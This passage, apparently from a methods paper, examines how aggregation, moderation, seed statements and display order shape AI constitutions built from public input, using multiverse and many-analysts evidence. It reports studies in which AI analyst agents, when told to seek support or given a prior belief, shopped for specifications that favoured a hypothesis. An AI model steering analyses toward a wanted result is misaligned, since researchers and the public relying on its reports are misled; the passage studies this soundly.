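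Testing other ways to merge and reword the statements would require new people to do that work, but the public input could stay the same. A second team could write its own principles from the same selected statements, much as independent teams in a many-analysts study work from the same data. The three people who merged statements for Huang and colleagues each produced a version before agreeing on one. Those separate versions would be useful here because they are real alternatives made by competent people. Agreeing on a single version reduces any one person's influence on the constitution, but it also hides how much the three versions differed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the aggregation rule, the merging and the rewording all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", the usual term for the choices open to an analyst.

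Varying the choices in the first three rows of the table requires new participants. Testing three seed lists, two submission rules and two screening policies in every combination would take 12 separate runs, or 12,000 participants at 1,000 per run. The 576 combinations above require no new participants. A published multiverse analysis will therefore tend to cover the choices that can be varied without recruiting more people, whether or not those choices matter most. If the principles barely change across all 450 specifications, organisers can say that the result is stable given these participants and these statements, but not that a different seed list would have produced the same result.

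### OpenAI's ranked answers

In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment work, participants ranked answers to prompts, so OpenAI had no set of rules to moderate or merge. It had to make choices at other steps, several of which involved language models.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt, OpenAI generated three answers meant to cover different realistic opinions and added a fourth from its GPT-4o model. Participants could express preferences only among these four answers, which made them a kind of option set.

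To find out where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker had earlier training on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the text. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from the ranker's interpretation and not from the Spec.

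OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI also ran two versions of the automated method, one that read conversations in large batches and one that read them individually, and reports "substantial overlap" between their proposals. This compares alternatives at one choice point, but without a figure for the overlap, readers can't judge how stable the proposals were.

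In the last step, OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some and rejected others, weighing them against its safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the data could not show. Changes to the higher-ranking rules of the Spec were less likely to succeed. An outsider can rerun a ranking model on the public dataset but not this review, so any multiverse analysis would have to hold the review fixed or stop at the list of proposals. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

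### From rankings to rubrics

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a newer project from the same company, makes the aggregation step easier to examine. It uses another part of the same study, in which participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Language models filtered out unusable entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

The researchers released two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. For the core version, they rewrote and merged criteria with the help of a language model, then kept up to four highly rated ones per prompt that don't conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version contains one criterion against adding moral or religious commentary and another in favor of including relevant Islamic context, while the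 core version contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

The two versions also use different scoring rules. In the full version, each criterion an answer meets adds its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 8 by one person adds 8, while one rated 5 by 16 people adds 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If the rule ignored the number of raters, the first criterion would count more. In the core version, all criteria count equally.

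Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people to rank three answers to each of 140 prompts. The two versions ordered pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, and each matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. So the choice between them made little difference to which answer scored higher. But the comparison covers only two sets of choices. Two rubrics can also favor the same answer for different reasons, and those reasons matter more to someone who wants to write principles than which answer scores higher. The researchers state that other prompts, populations and aggregation choices would lead to different rubrics and scores.

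### Principles without a vote

Language models can also do nearly all the work between raw comments and a finished constitution. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) combined two existing datasets. In one, people had explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. In the other, people had described in their own words which principles an AI should follow.

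A language model first rewrites each comment as one or more candidate principles. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, placing candidates with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm groups the neighbours. For each cluster, a language model summarises the five candidates nearest the centre. The last step is to score the summaries and keep the top five from each dataset.

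There are choices at every step. For the explained preferences, Bell and colleagues set the similarity threshold for clustering at 0.42, which they found suitable. For the general principles, they used a method designed to keep different groups' values represented and assumed that each cluster should stand for at least three contributions. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), picks one candidate at random from each cluster instead of summarising several, so its wording can depend on which candidate is picked.

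The scoring rules differ as well. For principles from explained preferences, a language model applies the principle to past comparisons and tries to predict which answer people preferred:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant comparisons}+9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all three relevant cases scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that is right in 210 of 300 scores 210/309, or 0.68. A rule about a rare but serious danger can therefore score lower than a rule about clear formatting. General principles have no such predictions to check, so the method favors clusters whose members lie close together, as a rough stand-in for consensus. But closeness measures how similarly people phrased an idea, not how many others would reject it.

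In a survey of 51 people, 40 preferred the new constitution for governing AI in the United States over one produced by the earlier method. The earlier method's list was almost entirely about style, with rules such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", while the new one also covered impartiality and false information. The comparison changed several things at once, including the clustering, the summaries and the addition of the second dataset, so it can't show which change explains the preference. The data probably played a large part. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general statements and 0.7% of the explained preferences, and words related to tone appeared in 25.5% and 3.6%, respectively. Different people wrote the two datasets, but the gap suggests that asking for rules, as Huang and colleagues did, and asking for reactions to answers, as OpenAI did, can bring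 up different subjects before anyone chooses how to aggregate the responses.

Another choice is which language model to use, both for writing the principles and for scoring them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes that different models can find different principles in the same preferences and can apply the same principle differently. An analyst would have to vary the writing and scoring models separately.

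Participants in this procedure do not vote on principles. Bell and colleagues stress that their scores are not expressions of public support and that developers should have the people concerned discuss and ratify any constitution before using it. Developers who follow that advice will face many of the same choices as Huang and colleagues, including who votes, on what wording and with what threshold.

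## Which alternatives count as defensible, and who should list them?

Researchers rarely explain why they consider each option in a published multiverse analysis defensible. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) sort analytic decisions into three types. In a Type E (equivalence) decision, the analyst has good reason to expect the alternatives to work equally well, so the choice is arbitrary. In a Type N (nonequivalence) decision, one alternative is better than the rest, or the alternatives answer different questions. In a Type U (uncertainty) decision, nobody knows enough to tell whether the alternatives are equivalent. Del Giudice and Gangestad would let an analyst combine equivalent alternatives, leave out clearly worse ones, and treat any analysis that includes uncertain ones as exploratory.

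### How a careless list misleads

Del Giudice and Gangestad worry mainly about how fast the combinations multiply. Five choice points with two alternatives each give 32 specifications. If one alternative is clearly better at every point, only one of the 32 (3%) uses the better alternative throughout. With three alternatives at each point, that share falls to one in 243 (0.4%). The median result then mostly reflects specifications with at least one worse choice, although the size of the grid makes the analysis look thorough. They call such an analysis a "black hole" because a real effect can disappear in it.

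One of their examples is a 2019 analysis by Orben and Przybylski of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One questionnaire in the analysis has 25 questions, and about 80% of the variation in its full score is signal rather than noise. The expected share of signal falls to 39% for a score based on four questions and 14% for a score based on one. The analysis used more than 15,000 of these shortened scores. Noisy measures usually make an association look weaker, so including thousands of them can pull the median estimate towards zero.

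A multiverse analysis that mixes different questions can exaggerate the uncertainty. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) describes a set of multiverse analyses by Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) that found large variation in results. When Auspurg (2025) reanalysed them with one clearly defined question, many of the models that had produced much of the variation were no longer justified.

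Rohrer and colleagues find the three categories sensible in theory but expect problems in practice. Social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so many choices will fall into the uncertain category. How researchers classify a choice will also depend on their knowledge of the subject and of statistics.

### Sorting the choices in a public vote

Methods for filling in missing votes come close to being equivalent alternatives. An analyst could keep the averages that Polis uses or fill each gap with the average among participants who voted similarly on other statements. Both estimate how the person would have voted, so an analyst can test them by hiding a few thousand votes that participants did cast and checking which method predicts them better. If the methods do about equally well, both belong in the grid, but if one does much worse, the analyst should drop it. The test is imperfect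 because people who left early may differ from those who stayed, and there are no later votes from them to check the estimates against.

Majority support and proportional representation are different goals, so a list chosen for one is not an estimate of the list chosen for the other. A majority rule selects the statements with the most supporters, while a proportional rule selects a list that gives each sizeable group of participants its fair share. Suppose that 60 participants support one set of statements, the other 40 support a completely different set, and the organisers want five statements. Ranking by overall agreement takes all five from the larger group's set, while a proportional rule takes three from the larger group's set and two from the smaller group's.

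Moderation can fall into either category. Two equally competent moderators who apply the same written criteria are interchangeable, so a multiverse analysis should include any differences between them. But two moderation policies can have different purposes. A policy of removing only nonsense leaves the public free to ask for anything, whereas one that also removes rules that training could not bring about limits the public to what the developer can currently deliver. The number of opinion groups probably belongs in the uncertain category, since nobody knows in advance whether the participants form two camps, five or none.

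### One grid or one per aim?

Rohrer and colleagues provide arguments for both approaches. If the purpose is to answer one question, mixing in others defeats it. Different questions need not have the same answer, so the spread between the answers doesn't show how reliable any of them is. In the invented case, the larger camp's fourth most popular statement clearly makes the list under the majority rule and clearly misses it under the proportional rule. A grid that combines the two rules gives the statement an inclusion share of one half, which makes its support look shaky.

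A combined grid makes more sense if the purpose is to criticise a process. Rohrer and colleagues point out that researchers often state their questions ambiguously and may switch between versions without noticing, so the question itself becomes one more thing they can adjust. Organisers have the same freedom if they announce that "the public chose these principles" without saying whether they mean the principles with the most supporters or a list that represents everyone. A grid limited to majority rules would hide how much the result depends on which meaning they choose. Separate analyses also give readers more to work through.

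It seems better to run a separate analysis for each aim and compare them. The analyst runs the same specifications either way and only pools the results differently. A reader can then see how stable the majority and proportional lists each are and how much they differ. Organisers who promised a majority decision before the vote can defend their list with the majority analysis alone, while those who did not commit to a rule must also justify the difference between the lists. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) follows a similar rule. It marks any option that changes what an estimate measures, such as a longer time window in a study of short-term effects, and leaves it out of the main measure of robustness.

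### What independent teams find

In a many-analysts study, independent teams answer the same question with the same data, each using the analysis it thinks best. This can uncover alternatives that no single analyst would have listed.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known study of this kind, on whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Of its 29 teams, 20 found statistically significant evidence of bias (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng 2026, *ForkSCOPE*), so the odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower for dark-skinned players to almost three times as high. The analysts' prior beliefs about the answer were not strongly associated with their results, and the ambiguity of the question seems to have mattered more. Rohrer and colleagues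 cite a reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), who found that the variation shrank greatly when they kept only analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity.

Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and the estimates again varied widely. They then classified each team's decisions. According to Balaji and colleagues, the factors this identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results and left 95.2% unexplained. All the teams had the same data, so most of the unexplained variance must come from unrecorded decisions, overly coarse categories, combinations of decisions, or mistakes. Any list of choice points for public input, including the one in the previous section, may also miss important sources of variation. An organiser who varies six listed choices therefore can't assume that the results will vary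 as much as they would between competent teams.

An organiser could recruit teams to reanalyse public votes and test how much of their disagreement comes from an ambiguous brief rather than from their methods. Half the teams would receive a vague brief, such as "produce the principles that reflect the public's views", and the other half a precise one, such as "select the 30 statements with the broadest majority support". If the lists from the vague brief varied much more, much of the disagreement would be about what "the public's views" means. If the lists varied about equally under both briefs, the technical choices would deserve more attention. Teams should also submit their code and their notes on merging and rewording, since a short report leaves out many of the decisions behind a list.

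### AI analysts and the effect of instructions

Gao and Xiao cite a project in which human replication teams spent an average of 13 active days reproducing one article and checking its robustness, even with the original data and code. Several groups of researchers have therefore given the work to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and react to the results.

Bertran and colleagues used three datasets: the one on soccer referees, an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and a long-running American election survey. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate and left the other choices to it. They tested four language models, each under five sets of instructions, for a total of 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and accepted 3,303 (67%). Results still varied widely among the accepted runs, and in the election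 survey some runs found a positive effect while others found a negative one.

The instructions made a large difference. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others that it was plausible, and asked two more groups to look for support for it.

| Instruction to the agent | Runs that the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Neutral wording | 23% |
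| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Find supporting analyses within conventional practice | 53% |
| Search aggressively for a supporting result | 57% |

Changing the instruction from the most sceptical to the most aggressive raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points in the election survey and by 66 in the programming experiment. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The auditor removed many of the slanted runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The choice of language model also affected the conclusions, especially for the soccer and programming data.

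An organiser who asks an AI agent to "confirm that these principles are robust" gives it much the same instruction as the one in the fourth row. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their data and code, and organisers who use agents should do the same. They also warn that models may share blind spots, so a thousand runs of one model are not a thousand independent analyses. A Claude model that merges the public's proposed rules for Claude might also favour familiar wording, because it has already been trained on Anthropic's principles. Using models from several developers would at least show whether this affects the results.

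Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one of the human soccer teams and let them fill in the unstated details. The new estimates clustered around the original one, so the undocumented details mattered little in that case. An organiser could do the same with a published description of a public-input process. If agents that follow the description arrive at very different lists, the description omits something important.

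### Where the differences arise

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents can reach different estimates even when they aren't encouraged to search for a particular result. They gave each agent a short statement of belief, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the two camps' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

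These findings differ from those of Bertran and colleagues, who saw only modest effects from changing how the hypothesis was framed. The difference may arise because agents in the newer study worked through ten rounds and could adjust their approach after each one. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they saw their results and decided what to try next, and it widened again when they chose which model to report. Of the 160 reports, 137 passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts reviewed 40 analyses, and for 31 of them at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. A reader who checks only the final analysis will therefore often miss the selection behind it.

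Because the agents logged every attempt, Miao and colleagues could map the alternatives on the immigration question. They added agents with no stated belief and collected more than 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed quality control and review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended strongly towards a negative conclusion, while those that used new arrivals tended towards a positive one. Agents with a stated belief tended to explore the measure that suited it.

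A statistical model given only the list of choices behind a specification could predict the sign of the estimate well. When comparing one positive and one negative specification, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is only loosely comparable with the seemingly conflicting 2.6% in the study by Breznau and colleagues, because one figure concerns the sign of an estimate and the other its size, and because the agents' specifications probably resemble one another more than those of 73 human teams do. Still, the 92% figure suggests that recorded choices can explain a lot when the record is complete and the model accounts for combinations of choices.

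Miao and colleagues use the map to ask how unusual a published result is. Their *m*-value has the same form as a two-sided p-value, but it compares the result with other analyses of the same data, where a p-value compares it with other possible data:

$$m(t_0)=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\,P(T\ge t_0)\}$$

Here *t₀* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. If 2% of acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.04. If researchers reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have an *m*-value below 0.05. The share was 13.5% among the human analyses of the immigration question, and 40% among the statistically significant ones.

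A list of principles has no single tail, but one could adapt the idea by calculating how much each specification's list overlaps on average with all the others. If only 6 of 200 lists overlap with the rest as little as the adopted list does, the organisers chose a procedure with an unusual outcome and should explain why. They may have a good reason, such as wanting a proportional list when most of the other specifications used majority rules. The figure also depends on which analyses are in the pool, so whoever builds the pool has a good deal of influence over the figure.

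The agents' results diverged after they had seen which choices led to which results. In a reanalysis of public votes, teams, whether human or AI, should therefore commit to a method before they see the list it produces, and they should log everything they try. For grouping and aggregation, an organizer could replace the text of every statement with a code number, so that teams can't favor a statement because of its topic. This wouldn't work for moderation and merging, which require reading the statements.

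### Decisions that no list contained

Miao and colleagues' agents had limited room to propose unexpected alternatives because, as Balaji and colleagues point out, the example specifications they received already varied along seven fixed kinds of choice. Bertran and colleagues' agents worked more freely. When the researchers sorted the resulting decisions into 21 predefined categories, 33% of the 1,120 decisions from one set of analyses fit none of them.

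Balaji and colleagues built a system, ForkSCOPE, that identifies alternatives from the analysts' code. It uses language models to extract each decision, groups equivalent decisions, and then works out which ones are alternatives to each other. Two options count as alternatives if a competent analyst could not use both in the same analysis. A person reviews the uncertain cases. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data and found 317 choice points. Only 17 were both seriously contested and reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. Bertran and colleagues' list had no counterpart for 60% of the most heavily used choice points, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses.

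They also compared the code with the written reports. They could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code from the reports, and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. This supports asking reanalysis teams for their code.

The count of 317 choice points is uncertain. Repeated runs on identical input found between about 281 and 317, though the common ones stayed the same, and the system tends to keep similar decisions separate, which inflates the count. Balaji and colleagues tested it on a single research question. Charting the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each, while Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 for an agent run of about 100 specifications. Making sense of the analyses may now cost more than producing them.

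The same approach would suit public votes. An organiser could let ten or twenty teams turn the same votes into principles without giving them a list of choice points, and then build the list from the choices they made. The teams would probably differ on some choices that the earlier grid left out, such as whether to drop participants who voted on very few statements or agreed with everything.

### Fixing the grid before seeing the results

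Exploring freely helps analysts find alternatives, but it also shows them how each one affects the result, which makes them poorly placed to decide which ones count. Gao and Xiao separated finding alternatives from judging them in their study of 324 finance papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, events such as a change in trading rules that affected some firms and not others. One agent listed the choices behind each paper's main claim, a median of 26 choices with 215 options. A second agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid and picked the four to eight choices it considered most important. It then fixed the grid and the statistical test before any agent estimated an alternative specification. The agents could not read published critiques of the paper they were analysing.

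The grids contained 62,409 specifications in total. On average, 25% of a claim's specifications kept the published direction and reached statistical significance at the 10% level. Fragile claims explain only part of the shortfall, because the agents had to rebuild most of the datasets and reproduced only 42% of the original estimates. Among the claims they reproduced, the average share was 41%.

Two of their checks would be useful for public input. First, they recalculated the results with only the options rated valid. The average share barely changed, from 24% to 23%, so the borderline options had little effect here. Second, they checked whether their auditor had excluded any of the original authors' choices, and found at least one such exclusion in 259 of the 324 papers. Restoring those choices in a second grid for these papers raised the average share from 23% to 26%. Outsiders who reanalyse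 a public-input process should also build a second grid that restores any of the organisers' choices they excluded. Otherwise the organisers will complain, with some justification, that the grid was rigged against their procedure.

Fixing the grid early prevents the auditor from choosing options by their results, but it doesn't show that the auditor chose well. Gao and Xiao ran each paper once with a single auditor and acknowledge that they don't know how much the results would have changed with a different auditor. An organiser could have two or three auditors build grids independently and report the results for each grid.

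### Rigging the grid

An organiser can make a list look stable using only defensible options. Suppose statement B makes the list under group-aware consensus but not under overall agreement. With one version of each rule, its inclusion share is 50%. If the organiser adds three more versions of group-aware consensus that differ only in the small numbers added to the vote counts, B appears in four of five specifications, or 80%. A critic could instead add three slightly different versions of overall agreement and reduce B's share to 20%. Checking the options one by one would reveal nothing wrong with either grid.

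Another way is to change only one choice at a time. The original specification supported 81% of the claims that Gao and Xiao reproduced and could match to an original specification, under the grid's own statistical test. On average, 64% of specifications with one choice changed supported the claim, compared with 47% of those with three or more changed. An organiser who reports only single changes will tend to make a list look more stable than it is.

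Researchers can skew the choice of alternatives without acting in bad faith. Rohrer and colleagues warn that without preregistration, researchers may end up deciding whether two options are equivalent based on which judgment supports their result. They also describe a case in which two teams produced competing multiverses. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the link between technology use and teenagers' well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disagreed with some of their decisions, ran their own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

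Short and colleagues recommend preregistration, which in a public-input process should happen before voting opens, when the organisers can't yet know which statements would benefit from which rule. Preregistration is much less useful for a reanalysis of votes that are already public, as they are for Collective Constitutional AI, because anyone could have tried the alternatives first. It also doesn't ensure a fair list, since an organiser can preregister five harmless variations and leave out the one that would change the result.

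Letting outsiders nominate alternatives addresses that weakness. Balaji and colleagues mention a tutorial by Heyman and colleagues (2025) on having independent raters judge which analysis paths are equivalent. For public input, an organiser could invite critics, other organisers and affected groups to nominate alternatives before the vote, and publish a reason for each one it rejects. The grid needs some limit to stay manageable, so the organiser could reasonably require nominators to name a real process that used the alternative or explain which aim it serves better. The analyst could then run disputed options separately, as Gao and Xiao did with the authors' own choices, so readers can see whether the dispute affects the list.

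### Should participants have a say?

Participants have a much stronger claim to decide the aims of an analysis than its technical details. Most have no special knowledge of technical points, such as how to fill in missing votes, and no particular reason to care about them. But a statistician is no better placed than a member of the public to decide whether a list of principles should follow the majority or protect smaller groups. It would also be odd for an organisation to claim that its principles come from the public after its own staff had settled what counts as public support.

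If participants choose the aggregation rule, somebody still has to design the vote on how to vote, an objection Beltoft and colleagues raise about participatory procedures in general. A large group can also use a majority vote to reject a rule that would have protected a small one, and participants who choose after seeing the results can pick the rule that favors the statements they like.

A multiverse analysis reduces both problems, because participants don't have to settle on a single rule. Organisers could explain two or three aims in plain language before voting opens, ask participants which ones they consider fair, and run a separate analysis for every aim that a reasonable minority, say 10%, supports. A majority could then add an aim to the analysis but not remove one. The organisers would still have to decide which list to adopt, but participants could see what their votes would have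 produced under the aims the organisers didn't choose.

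## How far does the result depend on which statements are written, shown and removed?

Gelauff's August 2026 study of past Polis conversations provides the broadest evidence on seed statements, moderation and display order. Because the study is observational, it shows what organisers did and how people voted, but not how the same people would have voted on a different set of statements.

### Results from 119 conversations

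Nobody keeps an index of Polis conversations, so Gelauff searched the web for published data, found 271 usable conversations, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. Together they contain 43,542 statements and about 6.5 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements and ran for 11 days.

The 119 conversations are not a random sample. They leave out organisers who never published their data, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them. The data rarely record when a moderator approved or rejected a statement, so Gelauff inferred this from the timing of the votes. The topics also vary widely, so the percentages may differ for votes on AI behavior.

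Organisers wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting opened. In the median conversation, these made up 17.6% of the final statements. Organisers also added statements during the vote in 61% of conversations. Participants were less likely to agree with the opening seeds than with anything that came later:

| Author of the statement | Statements with majority agreement |
|---|---|
| Organisers, before voting opened | 70.1% |
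| Organisers, during the vote | 81.6% |
| Participants | 84.2% |

The first and last rows cover only statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author. An organiser who had put only the opening seed statements to a vote would probably have reported a more divided public.

The gap has several possible causes, which the data can't separate. Some organisers write divisive seed statements on purpose. Huang and colleagues, for example, included eight they considered potentially controversial. Gelauff suggests that participants may feel pressure to write something agreeable after reading many agreeable statements. Moderation probably adds to the gap, because the participants' figure counts only approved statements and organisers don't reject their own.

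Moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, though a few very large conversations dominate that figure. Gelauff took 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes from others before removal and compared them with statements in the same conversations that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, 6.7 points more passes and 2.6 points more disagreement, though the 95% confidence interval for disagreement runs from −1.0 to 6.4.

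This pattern suggests that moderators mostly remove confusing or irrelevant statements, not unpopular opinions. But the comparison leaves out every statement that a moderator rejected before others could vote on it, as normally happens under strict moderation. An average over many conversations could also hide a few moderators who did suppress opinions they disliked.

Moderation also affects what share of the statements each person sees. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements in 48 conversations where people could get through most of them, but on only 15% in 64 more open-ended conversations. People spent a median of 226 seconds on their first visit in both kinds, and cast 33 votes in the shorter conversations and 27 in the open-ended ones. A lenient moderator therefore tends to end up with sparse votes on many statements, instead of the nearly complete votes on a few that a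 strict moderator gets.

### How Polis picks the next statement

When people see only a fraction of the statements, the display order determines how much evidence each statement collects. Polis weights its random draw by a priority score, whose formula Gelauff derived from the source code:

$$p=\frac{P+1}{S+2},\qquad a=\frac{A+1}{S+2}$$

$$\text{priority}=\left[(1-p)(E+1)\,a\left(1+8\cdot2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

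*A* is the number of agree votes on the statement, *P* the number of passes, and *S* the total number of votes. *E* is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is larger for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor is a bonus for new statements that starts at 9, drops to 3 after ten votes, and approaches 1 as votes accumulate.

These are the priorities for a statement at the centre of the map (*E* = 0):

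| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 10 agree | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1.89 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone disagreed with. After thirty votes, the ratio is 961. If the first few participants pass on a statement, others may rarely see it. For divisive statements, *E* partly offsets the lower priority. At *E* = 1, the evenly split statement in the table would have a priority of 7.56, higher than that of the unanimous statement at the centre.

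Collecting few votes on unpopular statements also affects statements near a cut-off, though it may be a sensible use of people's time. Suppose 90% of each of two opinion groups would support a statement. If 100 people in each group vote on it, its group-aware consensus is (91/102)² = 0.80. If only ten in each group vote, the score is (10/12)² = 0.69, because the formula adds 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total, which pulls small samples more strongly towards one half. The effective cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI was 0.723, so the statement would have made the list with 100 votes per group but not with ten, despite the same level of support.

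Sparse votes also make it hard to tell whom a list represents. Imagine that 50 of 100 people agree only with statement 1, while the other 50 agree only with statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a list of statements 2 and 3 contains nothing the first 50 people agree with. Organisers can't spot this unless some people vote on at least two of the three statements. In Collective Constitutional AI, if Polis had shown the 275 statements equally often, about 19 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair, and fewer than three would have voted on all three in any given trio.

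In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) prove that a plan fixed before voting for which statements each participant sees can require an impractical number of voters to guarantee a representative list of statements. They propose showing each new participant the statements that look promising given the votes so far. In tests on data from Polis and Reddit, this produced roughly representative lists even though each person voted on only a small share of the statements. The drawback, which a fixed plan avoids, is that early voters influence which statements later voters can vote on.

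Polis gave every statement the same priority until it adopted its priority formula in January 2018, and a bug had the same effect from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff points out that the bug created a natural experiment. If display order is the main reason participants' statements get more agreement than seeds, the gap should be different in conversations the bug affected. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. An analyst would first have to find out which conversations were affected, which is harder when organisers ran their own copies of the software. Topics and organisers may also differ between the periods with and without the bug, so a change in the gap would not be conclusive.

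### Did the seeds matter in Collective Constitutional AI?

Huang and colleagues discounted the influence of their 21 seeds because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. They were roughly right about exposure. The first participants had to vote on all 21, but seeds made up only 7.6% of the final 275 statements, well below the share in Gelauff's median conversation. Late participants still saw some seeds. If every statement had been equally likely to be shown, someone who cast the required 30 votes at the end would have seen about two seeds before writing anything.

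Seeds can also influence people who never see them, because the first participants may copy the seeds' subjects and style, and later participants may then imitate those contributions. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, write that seeds help set the tone of a conversation and warn that seeding and moderation can silence voices or bias results. *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys* (2019) describes a survey method in which respondents read one another's answers. The researchers seeded a poll on a US presidential election with six answers typical of Clinton supporters and six typical of Trump supporters, then excluded all twelve from the analysis after identifying the opinion groups. They note that seeds can broaden respondents' view of a subject but can also bias the result.

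There is little direct evidence that participants imitate organisers' statements. Gelauff compared the statements that organisers added during a vote with participants' statements from before and after. Of the organisers' additions, 9.8% nearly duplicated an earlier participant statement, probably because organisers can't edit a statement on Polis and have to add a reworded replacement. Only 0.2% had a near-duplicate among later participant statements, which suggests that participants hardly ever copy an organiser's statement almost word for word. They may still pick up its subject or tone, and people who see their own idea already listed have little reason to submit it again.

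The seed statements were also candidates for the constitution. Five of the seven that the team had drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution contributed wording to the public one, compared with four of the other 14. The numbers are small, and participants did endorse these rules. But a phrase such as "the public's principles" doesn't distinguish ideas that participants raised themselves from company suggestions that they approved.

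An analyst could check the seeds' influence in two ways using existing data. Deleting the 21 seeds and selecting 95 ideas again would show how many places the seeds had taken, because statements from just below the cut-off would fill them. To look for imitation, the analyst could compare the subjects of participants' statements with those from the team's early pilots, some of which had no seeds. If pilot participants raised the same subjects without seeds, the seeds probably did little to steer the main vote. Many pilot submissions were out of scope, though, so too few may be usable.

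### When several statements express one idea

Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) shows how clones can change a result, using the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant. Suppose six people prefer Chinese food and four prefer Indian. If a second, nearly identical Chinese restaurant is added and the six split evenly between the two, the Indian restaurant wins with four votes.

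Clones have the opposite effect when people can agree with as many statements as they like and organisers select a fixed number. In this invented example, the organisers want the five most popular rules:

| Statement | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| The AI should be honest. | 0.94 |
| The AI should tell the truth. | 0.93 |
| The AI should not lie. | 0.92 |
| The AI should protect users' privacy. | 0.90 |
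| The AI should be easy to understand. | 0.88 |
| The AI should be accessible to people with disabilities. | 0.86 |
| The AI should give both sides of political issues. | 0.83 |

Without merging, three of the five selected statements are about honesty, and accessibility and political balance are left out. If the organisers merge duplicates after selecting five statements, only three rules remain, whereas merging first keeps all five ideas on the list. Someone could therefore keep a rule off the list by submitting several versions of a more popular one.

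Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting distinct ideas instead of statements when they set their cut-off. But someone still has to decide which statements express the same idea. They combined "be honest" with "tell the truth" but kept "not lie" separate. That is defensible, since a chatbot that refuses to answer has not lied but hasn't told the truth either. In the example, this grouping would give honesty two places and push political balance off the list again.

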